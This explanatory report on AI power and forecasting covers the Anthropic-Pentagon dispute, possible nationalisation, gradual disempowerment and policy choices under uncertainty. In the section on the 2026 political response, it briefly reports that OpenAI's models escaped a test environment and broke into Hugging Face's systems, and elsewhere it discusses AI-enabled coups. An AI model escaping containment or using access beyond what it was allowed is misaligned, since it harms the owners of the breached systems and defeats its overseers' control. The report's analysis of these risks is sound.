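A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how an AI company fares against a government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

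On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its AI. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to take the technology on the government's terms. Anthropic refused. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, and labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

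Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California called one of the designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform some military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had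 reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon meanwhile found other suppliers. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and announced that it would no longer depend on one AI provider (Fortune, 2026). In September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off them by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

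The government also acted against Anthropic's sales to other customers. According to Vested Finance's *When Governments Can Turn Off AI in 90 Minutes*, US officials citing national security reportedly gave the company 90 minutes in June to take its two most advanced models offline. A formal order then required licences to supply those models abroad or to foreigners.

Anthropic survived this comfortably, with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 85 times the value of the lost Pentagon contract. A photograph in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) shows its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a White House meeting on AI four days after the September ruling. The company was rich enough to refuse the government and influential enough to still be included in such meetings, but it lacked the market power to make the Pentagon accept its terms because OpenAI, Google and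 others had models that could do similar work.

The result might be different for the only company with AGI. The Pentagon couldn't replace that supplier in eight months, so the company could demand much more. But the government would also have a much stronger reason to take the company over.

### Requisition and nationalisation

A government has several ways to take control of a company without using military force, such as trying to compel sales under the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the law's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities could help either side. Asking a company to supply an existing product on new terms is a smaller demand than asking it to retrain a model to remove its limits.

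The government can also take private property if it pays fair compensation. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Buying all of them would cost $200 million, but 51% would give the government control for $102 million. Control of Anthropic could cost far less than half of the company's value, because the government would need only the founders' share and the trust's, neither of which carries any right to profits. The government would probably have to pay something, since control has value, but it might be far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking.

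Porcaro thinks a seizure is unlikely soon and that a court might reject such an unusual method. A president acting without Congress would also face the precedent of 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Engineers might also leave if the government seized their company. This risk helps protect a company whose staff build each new model, but it would protect an AGI developer much less if the system could do the research without them.

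Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation among its political risks, though Porcaro suggests that the document may overlook a cheaper kind of takeover. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies write these legal warnings to avoid being sued, so they show that the risks are conceivable but not how likely they are.

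States can stop a company without seizing anything, by cutting off what it needs. Governments control the land that data centres sit on and regulate the grids that power them. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines made by only one company, based in the Netherlands. A company that depends on these resources can't easily defy the states that control them, at least until it can replace the resources.

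State control would move the power of AGI to different people without necessarily spreading it more widely. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. A president who controlled the only AGI would also command an army, which no AI company does. Government action is therefore good evidence that no company will dominate, but much weaker evidence that nobody will.

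### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, organisations have less reason to care what people want. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a competitor that lets AI make them, and a government that gets most of its taxes from AI firms may listen to them more than to voters.

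80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* notes that industrial nations needed educated citizens to stay competitive, which helped democracy to flourish. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens' work and taxes less, and many are autocracies. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, remained a democracy after oil made it rich. Many countries likewise have strong democratic institutions now, before AGI.

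Critics also point out that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. People could own shares in AI companies and use AI advisers to follow politics and defend their interests better than they do now. Honest, capable advisers would warn users who were losing control. This is a strong reply to the claim that cheap AI labour naturally leads to disempowerment. It is weaker when countries compete, because voters who see the danger may still accept it if they think slowing down would leave them vulnerable to a rival. Pensioners also live in societies that depend on other people's work, so their success doesn't show how voters would fare in a society that didn't need human work.

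The task model of the economy suggests that workers might lose their bargaining power late and suddenly. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, every task is essential, so a strike by everyone still working would cut output to zero whether people did half the tasks or only the last 5%. Workers would lose this power only when machines could do those last tasks too. But fewer and fewer people would hold it, since an accountant whose job had been automated would have no work to withhold. Strong unions in a few essential jobs would therefore be weak evidence that people in general were keeping their influence.

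### Why power is harder to forecast than profit

A company's profit depends on the choices of many customers, and some of the errors in predicting those choices cancel out. If a million customers each independently have a 50% chance of renewing a subscription, the number who renew will almost certainly be between 498,000 and 502,000. Real customers influence one another, so actual forecasts are less precise, but having many customers still makes the total easier to predict.

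Power often depends on the decisions of a few people. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action by two votes to one, so one judge in the majority could have changed the result. If three judges each have a 50% chance of siding with a company and decide independently, they will split two to one three quarters of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the judges' chances exactly couldn't tell who would win. Nobody could have used market data to predict that Anthropic would refuse Hegseth's ultimatum, or that he would carry out his threat.

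Power, unlike profit, has no agreed unit of measurement. Lobbying budgets show how much a company spends on influence but not how much it gains, and market shares don't show whether a government would let the company refuse its demands. The best test is an open conflict, but even that can end without a clear winner. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, the company kept its limits on the use of Claude, and the Pentagon removed Claude from its work. Two forecasters who had predicted opposite winners could each cite these events as proof.

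## Forecasts that change the outcome, and decisions without a reliable forecast

Investors, voters and officials act on forecasts about AGI, and their actions change the outcome being forecast. AGI may also change the economy so much that relationships found in past data no longer hold. Governments and companies must still make decisions, so they need ways to choose well without a reliable forecast.

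### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A *self-fulfilling* forecast comes true because people believe it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. A *self-defeating* forecast turns out wrong because people believe it, as when drivers hear of a coming traffic jam and take another road.

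Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, was partly self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues describe how the chip industry made it a shared plan, because each firm expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up. Forecasts about AGI can work the same way. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of building AGI if it raises $100 billion and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Investors will provide the money only if they expect success, so the right forecast depends on what they expect, and studying the technology alone can't show which forecast to publish.

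According to Belsunces Gonçalves, promoters of AGI also create a sense that the chance to invest is about to disappear, so investors commit money before they can check the promise. A forecast of profitable AGI may help bring about the technology but prevent the profits, because the money it attracts also funds rivals.

A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for it. Suppose AI would eliminate 40% of entry-level office jobs if nobody saw it coming, but each percentage point in a published forecast prompts students and governments to save half a point. Publishing 40% would cut the loss to 20%. The forecast *f* that comes true satisfies:

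f = 40 − 0.5f, so f ≈ 27

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast can generally be found that stays correct after people react to it, if the outcome changes smoothly with the number published. There may be no such forecast if a single government makes the decision, because its response can change abruptly. Suppose officials will take over an AGI developer if the published chance that it will dominate the world exceeds 30%. The true chance is 5% if they act and 40% if they don't, so any forecast up to 30% is too low and any higher one is too high.

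Successful warnings can also look like false alarms. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and few important systems failed when the date changed. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that did much less also had few problems, so people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

### The political response in 2026

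On 3 November 2026, US voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local votes, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In one Ohio city, they rejected four proposals to rezone land for industry. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters who were asked about data centres were worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. These voters were objecting to local effects of AI, not to forecasts of AGI. But companies are building so many data centres because they forecast enormous demand, so that forecast has indirectly provoked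 opposition that could slow construction. The voting results are weak evidence about how much computing power the country will have, because the towns that voted aren't a random sample and developers can build elsewhere.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" was a more direct response to a forecast of harm, which its signers were trying to keep from coming true. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They feared that AI systems might design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need, but didn't yet ask any company to slow down.

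Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

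Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and later proposed legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the choices of developers and governments change the probability of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He calls for required risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside laboratories, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He opposes a complete halt to development.

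VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that under Amodei's plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance but that firms making small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. His warnings may even attract investment, because calling for limits on a product makes it sound powerful.

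Regulators can act without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company pitched to investors, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC was investigating past events, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links its demands to growing public concern about what advanced models might do.

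Any forecast of AI investment or profit therefore includes an implicit forecast of politics. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for this reason. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The minister would learn much more from two forecasts, one with Amodei's waiting period and one without it.

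### Relations that hold only under old conditions

Even a forecaster who knew which policies governments would adopt might misjudge their effects. The *Lucas critique*, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the rules change.

A standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, US inflation was usually higher when unemployment was lower, and many economists thought a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected inflation, they raised wages and prices in advance. In 1969 unemployment was 3.5% and inflation 5.5%. In 1975, after a sharp rise in oil prices had worsened both, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation 9.1%.

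A tax on replacing workers with AI could have a similar problem. Suppose a study finds that firms replace fewer workers when AI costs more, and a government concludes that a tax announced now, to start in 2029, would save jobs. But firms might hurry to replace workers before the tax begins, so announcing it early could destroy jobs at first.

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This helps less with AGI, because AGI would change the technology and perhaps make some of the decisions itself.

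A *structural break* is a lasting change in how economic quantities relate to one another, whatever its cause. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. For 2000 it gave 6.9 billion people, still fairly close to the true figure of 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gave about 27 billion, but the true figure was 7.8 billion. Families had started having fewer children, and nothing in the earlier data showed when that would happen.

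Growth models in which incomes become infinite produce the same kind of curve, so they may fail in the same way. But a forecaster who extends a century of 2% growth into the future also assumes that the trend will not break.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people can calculate the chances of an outcome, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. People can calculate the chances from the structure of the problem, as with dice, or from many similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what proportion will, and can therefore treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, which economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*, a case is so unlike others that there is no group of similar cases from which to calculate. Knight thought uncertainty was the source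 of true profit, because competition would remove any gain that everyone could calculate in advance.

In a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, John Maynard Keynes wrote that for some questions "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". His examples included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in 20 years, when a new invention would become obsolete, and the position of wealthy people in the society of 1970. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately uncertain.

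The last two examples are close to the questions people now ask about AGI. Keynes added that people must act anyway, and that they do so by assuming the future will resemble the present, trusting current prices and copying one another. He warned that opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently.

### Whether to give probabilities at all

If Keynes was right, an estimated 14% chance of rapid AI progress may be only a guess expressed as a number. Supporters of numerical forecasts reply that verbal ones are worse. In 1951, a US intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. Two economists who call explosive growth "plausible" may disagree as widely about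 its probability without noticing.

Decisions also imply probabilities. If only money matters, a minister who declines to estimate the chance of a $50 billion loss but spends $1 billion to prevent it has in effect judged that chance to be at least 2%.

People can also check forecasts that are stated as numbers. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, the best forecasters did far better than chance. Rounding their forecasts to a few broad categories made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra precision was informative.

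Critics answer that most of those questions were resolved within about a year, and that many had a useful *base rate*, the frequency of similar past events. Forecasters can look up how often presidents lose office, but they have no past cases of AGI transforming an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that neither past cases nor a tested theory supports estimates of AI's risk to human survival, and that governments should not base policy on those estimates.

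A single probability also doesn't show how easily it might change. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of explosive growth might move to 3% or 30% after one good conversation, whereas no argument would change the 10% chance of drawing a red ball when one ball in ten is red. Ranges show some of this, as with the wide intervals that economists gave for growth after rapid AI progress.

The critics are right that such a probability isn't a measurement, but that doesn't justify returning to words like "plausible", which are based on no more evidence and are harder to check. A forecaster can give a number along with the range of values that seem reasonable and the evidence that would change the estimate.

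### Accuracy over decades

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, and most of it is discouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts, many of them about events several years away. On average the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation.

Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons. The study shows that some foresight is possible 25 years ahead. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, and the economy after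 AGI might change quickly and often.

Forecasts of AI itself have a worse record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. In their April 2026 review, they rate the robustness of trends in computing power and investment as high, but that of specific arrival dates and forecasts of economic impact as low. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been.

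Language models drafted most of that review, as it states, and human researchers directed, fact-checked and revised the work. Readers can check the studies it cites, but its ratings are judgments and deserve more caution. Models trained on published AGI forecasts may repeat the assumptions those forecasts share.

### Choosing between policies

A decision may not require an accurate forecast. Suppose a government can spend $20 billion now on a system to support and retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. If jobs disappear over ten years, the damage is $120 billion without the system and $20 billion with it. If they disappear within two years, the damage is $200 billion either way, because the system isn't ready in time. The table gives total losses, including the cost of the system, in billions of dollars.

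| Policy | Few jobs lost | Jobs lost over ten years | Jobs lost within two years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 | 40 | 220 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 120 | 200 | 80 |

A policy's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have in the same future. Waiting has a regret of $80 billion if jobs disappear over ten years, because preparing would have cut the loss from $120 billion to $40 billion. Someone who wants to minimize regret should therefore prepare, but someone who considers only the worst case should wait, because preparing would add $20 billion to the worst loss. Choosing the policy with the best worst case is thus not always cautious.

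The best expected result depends on the probabilities. If the three futures have chances of 80%, 15% and 5%, the average loss is $28 billion for waiting and $33 billion for preparing. At 60%, 30% and 10%, waiting loses $56 billion and preparing $46 billion. Preparing saves $80 billion in the middle future and wastes $20 billion in the others, so it is the better bet if the chance *p* of the middle future satisfies:

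80p > 20(1 − p), so p > 20%

Two officials who put that chance at 30% and 70% can agree to prepare without settling their dispute. But the method can't account for a future that nobody included in the table, and people may disagree about the losses as much as about the probabilities.

### Keeping options open and acting on measured events

The government could also spend $4 billion now on the law and design of the system, then build it if jobs begin to disappear. Suppose building it later costs another $18 billion and prevents $90 billion of the damage in the ten-year future. The losses in the three futures are then $4 billion, $52 billion and $204 billion. The average loss is about $21 billion with the first set of probabilities and $38 billion with the second, which is lower than under either original policy in both cases. Preparing fully now is better only if the probability of the middle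 future is above about 57%.

This option loses its value if the government fails to notice the change or argues for years about what it means. One solution is to agree in advance to act when a measured quantity passes a set limit, as the Windfall Clause does with profits. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, chose such a rule in November, and a development there now needs their approval if it would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Quartz reports that Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests for AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

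Any such threshold can become outdated as better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations. A company may also deliberately stay just below the limit. Exempting small companies partly answers Sacks's complaint, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that security rules should respond to what models can do in tests, while help for workers can respond to observed job losses if governments have already built the means to deliver it. They would reconsider forecasts of slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, those of the best public models will rise from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in about six months.

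A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. At that pace, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a response that takes two years to build has to start when they are still about a hundredth as long as the horizons that would cause the problem. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic tripwires work well, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable and policy changed little. They prefer indicators that prompt a review. That avoids a mistaken automatic response, but it gives officials another chance to delay.

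Reversible actions are useful when a trigger might be wrong. A government can lift a 90-day wait, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example by postponing a medicine that would have saved lives.

### Inaction and excessive precaution

Doing nothing because the outcome is uncertain is also a policy, and in the example it costs $120 billion if jobs disappear over ten years. Engineers design buildings to withstand earthquakes whose dates they can't predict. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

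Uncertainty doesn't justify every precaution either. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 quadrillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify almost any expense. Someone else can imagine an equally unlikely disaster that only faster AI progress would prevent, and justify spending $1 billion to speed it up. Without evidence for either disaster, the calculation doesn't help us decide what to do.

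Precaution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, such as research that nobody starts because of the rules. Supporters of a precaution should therefore explain how it would reduce the danger, compare it with other uses of the money and state what evidence would justify ending it. Amodei accepts some of these requirements. Lawfare quotes him as saying that an honest search for evidence of danger must be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". A waiting period, for example, could expire after two years unless independent evaluators had found that it prevented specific harms.
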